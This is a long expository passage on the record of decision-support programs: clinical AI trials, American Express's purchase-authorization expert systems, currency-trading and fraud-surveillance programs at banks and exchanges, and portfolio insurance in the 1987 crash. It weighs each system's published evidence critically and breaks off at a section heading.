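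The doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial was small, and errors in half the cases are probably more than a doctor would meet in practice. But a higher error rate should have made the doctors more suspicious, and they had recently been trained to look for errors. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence against the idea that training alone will solve the problem.

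### A language model in Nairobi clinics

The largest of the 2025 studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a program that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others worked without it. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have less training than doctors.

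AI Consult ran in the background while the clinician filled in the patient's electronic record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The clinician had to look at a red warning before continuing. Edward Hoffer had hoped to make DXplain work in much the same way.

Independent doctors then reviewed the records from a sample of visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report afterward that they felt better, so the study did not establish that fewer errors led to better health. Some of the improvement may also have been in record-keeping, because the reviewers judged care from the records and AI Consult could prompt a clinician to note something already done. Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried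 out the study, and both companies had an interest in a good result.

Even with these reservations, it is the strongest evidence that language models can help in ordinary practice. The arrangement also reversed the usual roles, with the clinician deciding first and the program checking the decision. The clinician therefore did not start from the program's answer, and a missed warning left the patient no worse off than without the program. A false warning could still have persuaded a clinician to change a correct decision.

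### Loss of skill

Doctors need practice to maintain the skills for reviewing a program's advice, and they may get less of it when the program does the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some systems now mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that had introduced such a system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Chance alone would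 produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The same centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more hurried. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent. Since the system is supposed to help doctors find more adenomas, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, although doctors may get used to waiting for the marks on the screen much sooner.

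The Leeds abdominal pain program had produced a milder pattern in the 1970s. The doctors lost much of the benefit when the first trial ended, but they showed no sign of being worse than before it.

Clinicians in Nairobi may have learned from the program. As the study went on, those with AI Consult set off fewer serious warnings on their first attempt, which suggests that they had begun to avoid the mistakes it looked for. They might instead have learned what to write to avoid a warning. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same clinicians without the program.

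## The American Express program for unusual purchases

American Express used a program called the Authorizer's Assistant to help decide whether customers could charge purchases that its ordinary computer checks would not approve. As in medicine, a person handled the doubtful cases with the program's advice. But a mistake usually cost the company some money or embarrassed a customer, and the company could discover a mistaken approval within weeks.

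An ordinary credit card has a limit, so a computer can approve a purchase by checking that it stays within that limit. The American Express charge card had no preset limit. Butler Cox's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) explains that customers could owe any amount as long as they paid the whole bill at the end of the billing cycle. The company therefore had to judge, for each large purchase, whether the customer would pay.

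### From the shop to the authorizer

American Express's mainframe approved most purchases using statistical criteria. Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a purchase typically needed a person's approval if the customer had not paid earlier charges, or if the size or frequency of the purchases suggested fraud. Butler Cox, a London consultancy, counted 300 of these authorizers at four sites. They often had to search as many as 13 databases for one decision, and the company feared a bottleneck.

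The Authorizer's Assistant came between the mainframe and these employees:

1. The mainframe received a request from a shop and, if it could not approve the purchase, referred it to the program.
2. The program collected the customer's past transactions and other records.
3. It applied rules, based on the knowledge of experienced authorizers, to assess the customer's creditworthiness.
4. If the rules settled the matter, the program decided the case without a person. Otherwise it sent the case to an authorizer with a recommendation.
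5. The authorizer could ask the customer some polite questions by telephone, which the program supplied. A further screen listed the conclusions behind the recommendation and the company policy that justified each one.

The fourth step comes from *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), a paper by two American Express employees and one from the software supplier. *The Credit Assistant* doesn't give the share of cases that the program settled alone, or specify whether the program could refuse a purchase without a person.

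### A $5,000 rug

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the example of a usually prudent customer who wants to buy a $5,000 Oriental rug. American Express did not publish its rules, so the rules and the other figures below are invented.

The customer normally charges $600 a month and has paid every bill on time for nine years. The mainframe refers her rug purchase because it is far above her usual spending. One rule in the Authorizer's Assistant lets a customer with a long record of prompt payment charge up to ten times her monthly average in a week, or $6,000 in this case. Another rule checks for signs of a buying spree. She has charged nothing else that week, so the program approves the purchase and no authorizer sees the case.

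If she has also charged a $2,000 camera and $1,500 of jewelry in the past two days, the rug brings the total to $8,500. A thief may have her card, or she may be spending money she does not have, and the records cannot show which. The program sends the case to an authorizer and suggests questions to confirm who she is and how she will pay. If she can't confirm her address, the program recommends refusing the charge. If she can, and explains that she has just sold a house and is furnishing a new one, the authorizer may approve the charge even though the program has no rule about house sales.

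The program decided most cases much faster than a person did. A 1988 Los Angeles Times review of *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a book Edward Feigenbaum co-wrote, mentions a decision made within a second based on the past week's spending. Bobrow and colleagues had advised builders to choose tasks that take a specialist an hour or two. Authorizing a purchase must have taken far less, since the customer was often waiting in a shop, but the volume of cases made even a short task worth automating.

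### From pilot to full use

According to Butler Cox, American Express started the project in mid-1985, had a prototype by April 1986 and first used it on live cases in January 1987. The company wanted the pilot to prove that artificial intelligence had a place there and to collect the authorizers' knowledge. The team wrote the rules in ART, a shell from Inference Corporation, on a Symbolics workstation designed to run Lisp.

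Building the knowledge base was difficult, but Butler Cox reports that connecting the incompatible computers was harder. MYCIN's developers had decided that linking their program to the hospital's other computers was not worth the expense. American Express could hardly avoid linking its systems, because authorizers could not retype the contents of 13 databases while a customer waited. Other companies had similar trouble. Brad Allen, who helped build ART, told the Computer History Museum meeting that by about 1988 customers were tired of trying to link Lisp machines to mainframes.

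After the pilot, American Express paid for a full version that worked with its IBM mainframe, and in 1988 it deployed the program for its US Personal and Gold cards. Marilyn Stark, the director in charge, said production began in the fourth quarter of that year (*American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, Hernandez 2001). Dzierzanowski and colleagues date production across the United States to November 1989, so the rollout may have taken another year to reach every center.

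The number of rules kept growing. Wiseman (2003), in *Authorization Assistance*, quotes an old *Computerworld* article saying that the first prototype took almost six months to build and had 520 rules, and that the number later passed 1,000. By 2001, according to Stark, the core program had over 3,000 rules and the whole system had about 35,000. The company's credit policy had changed several times during development alone, and Kingston thought ART made such changes easy to handle.

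Kingston reports that in tests before the full deployment, the program made the correct decision in 96.5 percent of cases, compared with an average of 85 percent for human authorizers. Butler Cox gives nearly the same figures. The program thus made fewer than a quarter as many mistakes as the authorizers, but neither source gives the number of cases or explains who determined the correct decision. If senior authorizers did, the test measured how well the program agreed with them, much as PUFF's test measured agreement with its own expert. Kingston thanked an employee of Inference, the company that sold the software, for help with the article, so the figures may have come from Inference.

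### The work of 700 authorizers

*AI at AmEx*, a *Dr. Dobb's* column by the industry writer Harvey Newquist dating from after the summer of 1992, said that the program did the work of 700 authorizers and that estimates of the savings ran into the tens of millions of dollars. Newquist did not name a source for either figure. The *Computerworld* article also gave the figure of 700, and attributed to American Express a claim that the program saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

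It is hard to see how the program could have replaced 700 people if the company had only 300 authorizers in 1987. The figure may include people whom American Express would otherwise have hired as its business grew, since Dzierzanowski and colleagues described such programs as a way to support growth while controlling expenses. The claimed savings could also be mostly the wages of those 700 people, with little or no reduction in bad debts. If an authorizer cost the company $30,000 a year, 700 of them would cost $21 million.

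American Express does not seem to have published its losses before and after it introduced the program, or how many cardholders the program wrongly refused. Richard Barfus, president of MindBox, the successor to Inference, told Hernandez that client companies with a successful system did not want a press release because competitors might copy it. Publishing the program's rules would also have helped thieves plan purchases that it would approve.

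Supporters of expert systems gave little attention to the authorizers. The Los Angeles Times reviewer complained that Feigenbaum's book had only one vague paragraph on what would happen to workers whose jobs the computers took.

### An earlier failure and a successor

American Express had already tried a broader project, K:Base, and abandoned it amid internal politics and complaints that the supplier had promised too much. K:Base, begun in 1984, was a Lisp program for handling changes in exchange rates so that the company got the best value when it transferred money between countries. Dr. Dobb's attributes its failure to its broad scope, its complexity and the lack of a clearly defined task.

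The two tasks also differed in how much an expert could know. An experienced authorizer had seen thousands of customers pay or fail to pay, while exchange rates depend on events that no one in the company could have learned to predict from any file. This difference may have mattered as much as the difference in scope, though Newquist does not mention it.

In late 1984 Louis Gerstner, who ran American Express's card and travel division, set up a fund that initially paid the full cost of promising technology projects. The fund attracted about 80 proposals, of which five were chosen, and the company expected roughly half of its projects to fail. Some departments treated the fund as play money, so the company later made them pay part of the cost. Goldsmith (1990) wrote in *Beyond technology* that American Express saw success with new technology as primarily a management issue. The Authorizer's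 Assistant became famous because it was one of the successes, so it should not be taken as typical. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, lists it as one of the few successes of an industry that achieved little.

Its success led to the Credit Assistant, which helped analysts review accounts that the company's statistical models had flagged as risky. Analysts had needed an average of 22 mainframe transactions to resolve a case. The new program gathered the customer's income, payment history, credit bureau report and other records in one transaction, picked out the important facts and recommended an action, ranging from reviewing the account again in a few weeks to canceling the card.

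The Credit Assistant used forward chaining, which suited a task where the records were already on the computer. Unlike MYCIN and PUFF, it could also take account of time. A case might stay open for weeks, and different analysts might review it a dozen or more times in all. If one analyst had failed to reach the customer by phone, the program would recommend a letter, a fax or another call, and choose a date for the next review. It also applied each state's debt collection laws, since a method that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine.

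A team of nine built the program in 18 months, and American Express was using it across the United States by December 1991. The company estimated that it raised productivity by 20 percent and saved at least $1.4 million a year. The program ran on the mainframe, and its builders reported that the mainframe's release procedures made it difficult to change the rules quickly.

### What a wrong decision cost

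For a single purchase, American Express could not lose much more than the price. In another invented example, the company keeps 3 percent of each purchase as a fee and pays the rest to the shop. If the customer pays for the $5,000 rug, the company earns $150. If she never pays, it loses $4,850. For a purchase of price *A* and a probability *p* that the customer will not pay, the expected gain from approving it is

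0.03*A* − *pA*.

The company should therefore approve the purchase if the risk of non-payment is below 3 percent. It will sometimes be wrong, but over many purchases the fees will more than cover the losses. A hospital cannot offset one patient's death against other patients' recoveries in this way.

The formula also shows why the 96.5 percent figure is a poor measure of financial results. Suppose the program decides 1,000 purchases of $500 and gets 40 wrong. If all 40 are wrong approvals, they cost the company $19,400, more than the $14,400 it could earn in fees on the other 960. If all 40 are wrong refusals, the company loses only $600 in fees, plus any customers who leave.

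Because customers had to pay in full at the end of the billing cycle, the company could also detect an overly generous rule from unpaid bills within a month or two. In the meantime, the program could repeat the same mistake on thousands of purchases, so the total loss could be large even though each loss was limited. A group of thieves who discovered the weakness could have made the total much larger.

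### The customer refused by mistake

American Express could not tell from repayments whether the program had refused someone who would have paid, because a refused purchase left nothing to repay. To estimate how often this happened, the company would have had to approve a random sample of the purchases its rules rejected and see who paid. Without such a test, rules that were too strict could look successful because bad debts were low.

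Kingston gives examples of what the program could overlook. It could not consider what the name of a shop or restaurant might suggest about a purchase, or make allowances for a customer who explained that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby. An authorizer could do both, but only if the case reached one and the authorizer was willing to depart from the program's recommendation. The experiments with doctors suggest that people sometimes accept a computer's advice when they should not.

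Refused customers also had difficulty contesting the decision. The program displayed its reasons to the authorizer, but the customer might hear only that the company had declined the charge. A customer who didn't know the reasons could not point out that a payment had gone to the wrong account or that the unusual purchases were for a wedding. Even a successful complaint the next day would not help someone who had needed a hotel room that night.

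When the volume of cases was unexpectedly high, managers could use a control panel to let the Credit Assistant resolve more of them without human review. This was a sensible way to keep up with the work, but the cases were no easier to judge on busy days.

### How long it lasted

In 2001, Stark said that the Authorizer's Assistant had run around the clock since 1988 and that its original rules were still in production. It had moved from the Symbolics machine to an IBM workstation. Barfus, who had an interest in praising the system as head of the firm that had built it, added that five people maintained it, that it had never been down and that it now covered all of the company's cards in the United States and abroad.

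In April 2003, Wiseman quoted Jack Gray, who had worked on the program since the mid-1980s. Management had asked Gray's team to reassess the whole program, and he expected pressure to rewrite it in a language other than Lisp. The program had therefore been in full use for more than 14 years. American Express does not seem to have announced when it retired the program or what replaced it.

Machine learning probably took over at least some of the Authorizer's Assistant's work. In Emerj's *The Evolution of AI for Credit Card Fraud*, Dmitry Efimov of American Express recalled that when he arrived in 2014, machine learning had been around for probably more than 50 years, but the technique in use was less advanced. The Authorizer's Assistant only ever received purchases that the company's statistical checks could not approve, so better statistical models would have left it with fewer cases even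 if nobody had decided to replace it.

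## Programs that advised traders and programs that watched them

American Express gave up on K:Base, its program for exchange rates, but by May 1988 another New York company, the bank Manufacturers Hanover Trust, was using one it had built. TARA, the Technical Analysis and Reasoning Assistant, was meant to help the bank's currency traders decide whether to buy, sell or hold. A year later the bank built a second program, Inspector, to check those traders' deals for fraud and bad judgment.

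TARA's builders reported that it had repaid its whole development cost and earned an attractive return. Bansal, Kauffman and colleagues (1993), in *Financial risk and financial Risk Management Technology (RMT)*, also called it a success, and credited its flexibility, its ability to explain its reasoning and the support of senior managers. One of the four worked for the bank's successor and another had been a vice president in the group that helped develop TARA, so they were not outside observers.

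### A trading rule, worked through

The "technical analysis" in TARA's name means predicting prices from past prices and trading volumes, without estimating the underlying value of a currency or company. It was normal practice among currency traders. *Computational Learning Techniques for Intraday FX Trading* (Dempster, 2001) cites a survey in which 90 percent of respondents used it for trades within a day, and 60 percent thought it at least as important as economic information.

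A common technical rule compares today's price with its average over the past few days. In an invented example, a trader holds dollars whenever the closing price is above its five-day average and sells them when it falls below. The dollar closed at 1.80, 1.79, 1.78 and 1.77 German marks on the first four days.

| Day | Marks per dollar | Five-day average | What the trader does |
|---|---|---|---|
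| 5 | 1.76 | 1.780 | Stays out |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.778 | Buys dollars |
| 7 | 1.81 | 1.782 | Holds |
| 8 | 1.83 | 1.792 | Holds |
| 9 | 1.84 | 1.806 | Holds |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.816 | Sells |

The trader buys at 1.79 and sells at 1.81. On $10 million, that is a profit of 200,000 marks, or about $110,000. An average always lags behind the price, so a trader who follows the rule misses the lowest and highest prices but still profits from part of the rise.

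If the price had dropped back to 1.77 on day 7, the average would have been 1.774 and the trader would have sold at a loss of 200,000 marks. So the rule makes money when prices keep moving in one direction and loses it when they move back and forth. It does not include interest rates, elections or what a central bank is about to do. An expert system could combine many such rules and explain which of them led to its advice, but the advice would still depend on old patterns recurring.

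A program in this business could repay its cost fairly easily. The bank's typical currency deal was between $5 million and $10 million, according to *Inspector* (Byrnes, Campfield and colleagues, 1990). A 1 percent move in the right direction on $10 million earns $100,000, so five such deals could pay for a program that cost $500,000.

The builders' claim also leaves out what the traders would have earned without TARA. The traders chose which advice to follow, and a good trader may have ignored the worst of it. To measure the program's contribution, the bank would have had to record every recommendation, including those nobody followed, and work out the profit or loss on each. It would also have had to allow for risk, because a trader who doubles every position doubles the profit in a good year without predicting prices any better.

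### Christine Downton's bond rules

Pareto Partners, a London investment firm, went further and let a program manage money. The program was based on the expertise of one fund manager, Christine Downton, who chose among the government bonds of different countries. InvestmentNews wrote in about 1999 that Pareto had flown her to Hughes Research Laboratories in Malibu, California, where she spent weeks with researchers who modeled her methods. The interviews reportedly stretched over 18 months in all and produced about 2,000 rules that drew on some 800 pieces of economic data.

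This was a large knowledge engineering project. By comparison, MYCIN had almost 500 rules at its largest. Bonds also suit the method better than currencies do, because bond prices depend heavily on inflation and interest rates, and an experienced manager has definite views on how these develop. A hypothetical rule might be that the fund should hold more of a country's bonds if inflation there is falling and the bonds still pay much more than those of neighboring countries.

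In the mid-1990s the program managed $200 million, and its reported returns were about 3 percent a year above its benchmark index. By the time of the InvestmentNews article, it ran on a personal computer in Pareto's London office and managed $350 million. That was less than 2 percent of the more than $20 billion Pareto managed, though much of the rest may have been in kinds of investment the program didn't cover. Pareto does not seem to have published a full record of the program's returns or announced when it stopped using the program.

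### How much three good years can show

Suppose 100 trading programs have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any one year. About 50 will beat it in the first year, 25 in both of the first two years, and 12 in all three. The sellers of those 12 can then truthfully advertise three straight years of success.

The size of the gain is better evidence than the number of good years, but it takes a long time to mean much. A fund's lead over its benchmark varies from year to year. If the standard deviation of that lead is *s*, its average over *n* years has a standard deviation of

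*s* / √*n*.

If *s* is assumed to be 5 percentage points, since Pareto's figure is not known, the average over three years would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. A program with no skill would then come out 3 or more points ahead about 15 percent of the time. The fund would need (2 × 5 / 3)², or about 11, years for a real advantage of 3 points to be twice its standard deviation, a common minimum for taking a result seriously.

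MYCIN's judges could learn something from ten patients because each case gave them a lot to judge. A year of bond trading produces a single number, and much of it is luck. It is therefore impossible to tell from a short record whether the results of Downton's program came from her rules or from a few good years for the kind of bonds she preferred. The program may well have been good, since three points a year would be an excellent result for a bond fund and she presumably had a strong record before anyone built it.

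The other problem is that the public records are selective. Dempster repeats a warning from the economist Blake LeBaron that researchers tend to report only the trading rules that worked. Firms that sell their services to investors will likewise publicize a good year, while firms that trade with their own money will keep a profitable rule secret so that rivals cannot copy it. Systems that were kept secret or never finished leave little public record. Freedman (1993) wrote in *AI on Wall Street* that firms had quietly put many highly proprietary systems into use and abandoned others as unfinished prototypes.

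Some published claims were too vague to check. Bansal and colleagues wrote that PRISM, a pattern recognition program, had successfully predicted changes in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, but they did not say how many predictions it had got wrong.

### When the simple rules stopped paying

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing a rule on past prices, which gives them decades of data at once. But anyone who tries thousands of rules on the same prices will find some that fit by accident, so researchers usually choose rules using prices from one period and test them on prices from a later one.

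Neely, Weller and Dittmar (1997), in *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?*, did this with genetic programming. The computer starts with random rules, keeps those that would have earned the most and recombines their parts into new ones. On data from 1981 to 1995 that had not been used to choose them, the rules earned significant profits in all six exchange rates studied. Dempster puts the returns at between 1 and 7 percent a year. The rules for the dollar and the mark also did well in most of the other markets, which suggests that they had not merely fitted accidents in one currency's history. Neely and colleagues found no evidence that the profits were a reward for extra risk.

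Neely and Weller (2011), in *Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market*, reviewed the research and concluded that simple rules for trading the dollar were profitable for about 15 years, during the 1970s and 1980s, before the profits disappeared. More complex and less familiar rules continued to earn returns, though smaller ones. They thought this pattern fitted a market in which traders learn gradually, so an opportunity lasts until enough of them notice it.

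TARA began trading in 1988, when simple rules had been making money for years, so the bank's traders might have earned about as much from a simple moving-average rule. Even if the builders' report is entirely accurate, it may be a poor guide to how such a program would have done five years later.

A trading program also changes the thing it predicts. A patient's infection is the same whatever MYCIN concludes about it, but a trader who acts on a prediction that the dollar will rise has to buy dollars, and buying pushes the price up. In another invented example, a rule predicts a gain of 0.5 percent, and every $10 million that the program buys raises the average price it pays by 0.1 percent. If it buys *x* blocks of $10 million, its profit in dollars is

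10,000,000*x* × (0.005 − 0.001*x*).

Buying one block earns $40,000, buying two and a half earns the maximum of $62,500, and buying five earns nothing. A rule that works with a small sum may therefore fail with a large one. A test on past prices will miss this unless the researcher allows for the effect of the program's own purchases, which were not part of that history. Rivals who use the same rule add their purchases to the total, and when many programs sell on the same signal, the effect on prices can be far larger.

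### Neural networks and language models as investors

By the end of the 1990s several firms had turned to neural networks, which learned from market data instead of interviews. The results InvestmentNews collected were mostly disappointing. NeuWorld Financial's average portfolio had gained 68 percent over five years, against 141 percent for its benchmark. LBS Capital Management, which combined a neural network with an expert system built on its own researchers' knowledge, reported 20 percent a year over eight years, against 24.5 percent for its benchmark. At those rates, a dollar invested with LBS grew to $4.30, compared with $5.77 for the benchmark.

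Fidelity's Stock Selector fund shows that early success can be misleading. Its manager began using neural networks in 1991 and beat the S&P 500 by about 15 percentage points that year, but in 1998 the fund trailed the index by 13.9 points. NeuWorld's developers blamed their own poor record on research that had since ended, and said the year then under way had started much better. Institutional Investor's *robo salesman* reports that numerous attempts to use AI for trading and investment in the 1980s and 1990s failed.

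Language models have brought a new round of promising results in trading. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, objected that most of these results came from testing a small selection of stocks over short periods. They tested language-model strategies on two decades of prices for more than 100 stocks, and compared them with holding the stocks and with older trading methods. Most of the advantage reported in earlier studies disappeared. The language models traded too cautiously when the market was rising and took too much risk when it was falling.

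A test on past prices should favor a language model, which may have been trained on accounts of the 2008 crash, so the poor result is fairly convincing for the models tested. Newer models may trade better. Only a test on future prices would remove this advantage, but the bond fund in the earlier calculation would have needed 11 years of results, and developers now replace their models so often that none is likely to be in use for that long.

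### Freedman's explanation

Roy Freedman, who taught at Polytechnic University in New York and was also with the firm Inductive Solutions, tried to explain why some Wall Street systems had worked and others had not by comparing expert systems with mathematical models. Where a good formula exists, as for the price of some options, an expert system has little to add. It has the best chance where no formula works well but experienced people make good judgments, following much the same procedure from one case to the next. His main example was judging whether someone is a good risk for a loan, and his others included auditing and checking that traders obey the rules.

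Freedman thought expert systems fail when a task depends too heavily on judgment that keeps changing, which is hard to write down and harder to verify. Sometimes no expert knows enough in the first place. He reduced trading to two rules, "Buy low and sell high" and "Do it before anyone else." Anyone can write these down, but to apply them a trader has to know something others don't, and a rule stops providing that advantage as soon as others learn it.

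Freedman added that people do not want to hand a decision over completely. Analysts often rejected economic models that forecast better than they did, especially when they had to accept or reject the model's answer as a whole. He therefore favored programs that worked alongside an analyst and explained themselves.

The explanation fits American Express, whose authorizers followed a settled policy and could learn from customers who had failed to pay. It also resembles the conditions for success in a 1988 analysis by Coats, which called for a single narrow field with fixed rules and a task that takes an expert between a few minutes and a few hours. Mital, who quotes these conditions, thought the failure rate of financial systems was high for the money spent. Currency trading has few if any fixed rules, so TARA is hard to reconcile with either account unless its traders supplied the judgment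 themselves or the simple trading rules of the time accounted for most of its results.

Part of Freedman's argument is close to circular. He concluded that systems succeed when they represent the expert's thinking adequately, but a builder may find out whether they do only by seeing whether the system succeeds. His more useful observation is that a program looking for trades and one looking for misconduct go through the same steps, since both search a mass of market data for a rare event. But the second program looks for something that has already happened, so it doesn't have to predict prices. It has to recognize events that the bank's or the market's rules forbid, or that an experienced manager would find odd.

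### Inspector's nightly check

Manufacturers Hanover traded currencies at 23 locations around the world, which together made thousands of trades a day. The bank already limited how much its traders could risk, had other staff verify each deal and carried out periodic audits. But nobody had time to examine every deal, and according to Byrnes and colleagues, few people with the necessary knowledge would have accepted such tedious work.

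Inspector went into service in September 1989 and did this overnight:

1. The day's deals from all 23 locations reached the bank's New York headquarters at about 2 a.m.
2. A database, which kept six months of history, updated its statistics and trends for each branch.
3. The expert system applied its 75 rules to the new deals.
4. By 8:30 a.m. it had printed a report of anything unusual, with the details of the deals and an explanation.

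The bank needed only seventy-five rules for so much trading because the same rules applied at every branch, while the limits for each branch, such as what counted as a large deal, were in the database. With separate rules for each office, one change in policy could have required more than 35 edits. The builders had separated local facts from general knowledge, as the DENDRAL team had done when it moved atomic weights out of its code.

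The history also let the program treat one odd deal differently from a series of them. The bank did not publish its rules, but suppose one applies to deals priced more than half a percent from the market rate. A trader sells $5 million to a small company at 0.6 percent below that rate, which costs the bank $30,000. This could be a typing mistake, so the program only records it. If the database shows four similar deals with the same company in recent months, the trader may be passing money to a friend, and the program puts the whole series in the morning report.

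Some rules came from existing policy and from the experience of traders, managers and auditors. For others, the builders asked their experts to think of situations that had never happened and never should. This was a sensible way to look for new kinds of fraud, but the program could still detect only what someone had thought of. It also checked only recorded deals, so it would have missed any that a trader kept off the books.

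An alert did not prove anything, and Inspector could not stop a trade. The bank created a new job for an experienced currency specialist, who read the reports each day and investigated where necessary. Branch and regional managers received the reports by electronic mail. A specialist also read every draft that PUFF produced, but Inspector's specialist saw only the deals the program had picked out, so no one was likely to look again at a bad deal it missed.

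### The missing detection rate

Byrnes and colleagues wrote that Inspector should be judged on whether it covered every deal promptly, contained practical and clever rules, and became part of how the bank controlled its currency trading. It did well by these standards, but none of them required it to find a fraud. They argued that catching a single fraudulent trade would repay the program's cost many times over, which is very likely true, but they did not report how many frauds it had found or how many of its alerts were false.

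The missing numbers are important because fraud is rare. If the bank makes 5,000 deals a day and one in 100,000 is fraudulent, there will be one fraud among the 100,000 deals made in 20 working days. A program that flags 90 percent of fraudulent deals and one in 1,000 honest ones would raise about 100 false alarms in that time, or about 110 for every fraud it finds. Checking five alerts a day is manageable and far better than reading 5,000 deals, but after months of false alarms the specialist could easily accept an innocent explanation for a real fraud.

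The bank could not have calculated a detection rate from its records, because they left out any fraud that nobody noticed. It could have estimated one by planting fake bad deals, much as a laboratory could test its readers by giving them drafts that contained errors.

Byrnes and colleagues also valued Inspector as a deterrent, because the traders now knew that somebody reviewed their deals every day. Deterrence may have been the main benefit, but it would also make the program's usefulness harder to measure, since a bank would have few cases to report whether the program deterred fraud or missed it. Traders may also learn what gets noticed and stay just below it, and the rules would then slowly lose their value, as the currency rules did.

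### Deciding whether to investigate insider trading

The American Stock Exchange in New York used an expert system after an ordinary statistical program had raised the alarm. Insider trading means using important information that the public does not have to make a profit, or avoid a loss, on a company's shares. It usually happens just before an announcement. *Market Expert Surveillance System* (Lucas, 1990) describes the exchange's procedure as a funnel. One department looked for unusual movements in price or volume and referred suspicious cases to another, where an analyst and a supervisor decided whether to open an investigation. Out of thousands of possible cases, only a handful reached the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator.

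MESS, short for "Market Expert Surveillance System", the title of Lucas's paper, advised on whether to open an investigation. The exchange first wanted it for training, because the typical analyst stayed only a year. It had about 160 rules. Under one of them, if bad news was coming and the three largest sellers accounted for more than a certain share of the volume, this was evidence for opening an investigation. Lucas left out the exact share to avoid helping inside traders.

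The program reasoned backward from two goals, opening an investigation and not opening one, and gave each a weight. It combined the rules on each side with the same formula as MYCIN, but never subtracted one side from the other. It might report 65 for opening and 45 against, and leave the analyst to weigh them. This avoided MYCIN's problem of one contrary rule canceling many favorable ones, and it showed both sides to an analyst who might otherwise have settled on the first striking fact.

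Lucas compared MESS's results on eight cases with the judgments of the department's manager and two senior employees, who had also supplied its rules. By his count, they agreed in six. In another, the two experts who considered the case disagreed. In the last, MESS's scores favored an investigation by 78 to 73 because the price had moved so much, while all three experts opposed one. No one could have gained as much as $3,500, and the regulator was unlikely to prosecute over so little.

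The agreement in six of eight cases is weaker than it looks. The program's two weights were within ten points of each other in six of the eight cases, and in two cases the analyst had entered wrong information. One of these came out at 44 to 43. No one established whether any insider trading had taken place, so the test could show only whether the program agreed with its experts. PUFF's 96 percent had the same weakness.

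The experts' reasoning was less consistent than their rules. In one case all three decided against an investigation, each for a different main reason. In another, one of them gave a small potential profit much more weight than he had given it in the program. The manager tended to favor opening cases, while the senior employees tended to oppose it, perhaps because of the workload. Freedman would have expected such shifting judgments to cause trouble, but they did less harm here because the program only had to help people apply the department's criteria consistently.

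Afterward the manager required analysts to run MESS on every new insider trading case they had decided not to investigate. This was a good use of the program, since analysts would discover a mistaken decision to investigate as they worked on the case, while a case closed by mistake might never be looked at again. Another reason was that the printout, which listed every rule that had applied, helped the exchange justify its closed files when the regulator audited them. This gave the exchange a convenient defense whether or not the decision was right, especially since the analyst chose the period of trading the program examined, and the wrong period could change the weights.

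MESS cost less than $50,000, and about half of the work went into the screens and data connections. Analysts had complained about typing in prices, much as doctors had about MYCIN, so the exchange arranged to copy the figures from its mainframe. In February 1990 MESS was still a prototype, running on a personal computer in a separate room.

Later summaries made MESS sound more powerful than it was. Bansal and colleagues wrote in 1993 that it scanned thousands of transactions a day and picked out the few that might involve fraud, but that was the job of the statistical program that came before it. They did describe its use as experimental. Larger systems followed at the National Association of Securities Dealers, which policed much of the American stock market. By 2003 it had developed SONAR, which searched news stories and market data for signs of insider trading and fraud and passed its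 findings to human analysts.

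## The crash of October 1987 and the funds that sold by rule

By October 1987, American pension funds and other institutions had $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks under portfolio insurance, a rule for limiting losses by selling as prices fall and buying as they rise. On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent, and funds following the rule were among the heaviest sellers.

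Portfolio insurance was a fixed formula, not an expert system. It had no knowledge base and took no account of why prices were falling. But the crash was the period's largest test of many institutions trading by similar rules. A bank that followed bad advice from a program like TARA lost its own money, while the insured funds together sold enough to lower prices for everyone.

### The arithmetic of a floor

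An investor who wants protection against a fall in the market can buy a put option, which gives the right to sell at a fixed price. According to McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes*, too few put options on stock indexes were trading in 1987 for large funds to protect themselves this way. Portfolio insurers instead imitated an option by moving money between stocks and cash. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein of the University of California, Berkeley, developed the method from the theory of option pricing. Richard Bookstaber, who ran such programs for Chrysler, Ford and Gillette, recalls in *This Is the End* (2017) that people considered it the leading edge of market innovation.

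In one common version, a fund worth 100 sets a floor of 90, so it can afford to lose 10. It holds five times that amount, or 50, in stocks and keeps the rest in cash. If stocks fall 10 percent, the fund loses 5 and is worth 95. It can now afford to lose only 5, so its target for stocks drops to 25. It still has 45 in stocks, so it must sell 20.

In general, if a fund holds *S* in stocks, uses a multiple of *m* and sees prices fall by a fraction *r*, it has to sell

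(*m* − 1)*rS*.

Here the fund sells stock worth 20 (4 × 0.1 × 50). If stocks fall another 10 percent, the fund loses 2.5 and sells 10 more. Each loss is smaller than the one before, so in theory the fund never goes below 90.

In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) wrote that portfolio insurance works only if trading is cheap and prices move without sudden jumps. If a fund worth 100 held half its money in stocks, and stocks dropped 25 percent before it could sell, it would be left with 87.5, below its floor.

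### When many funds sell at once

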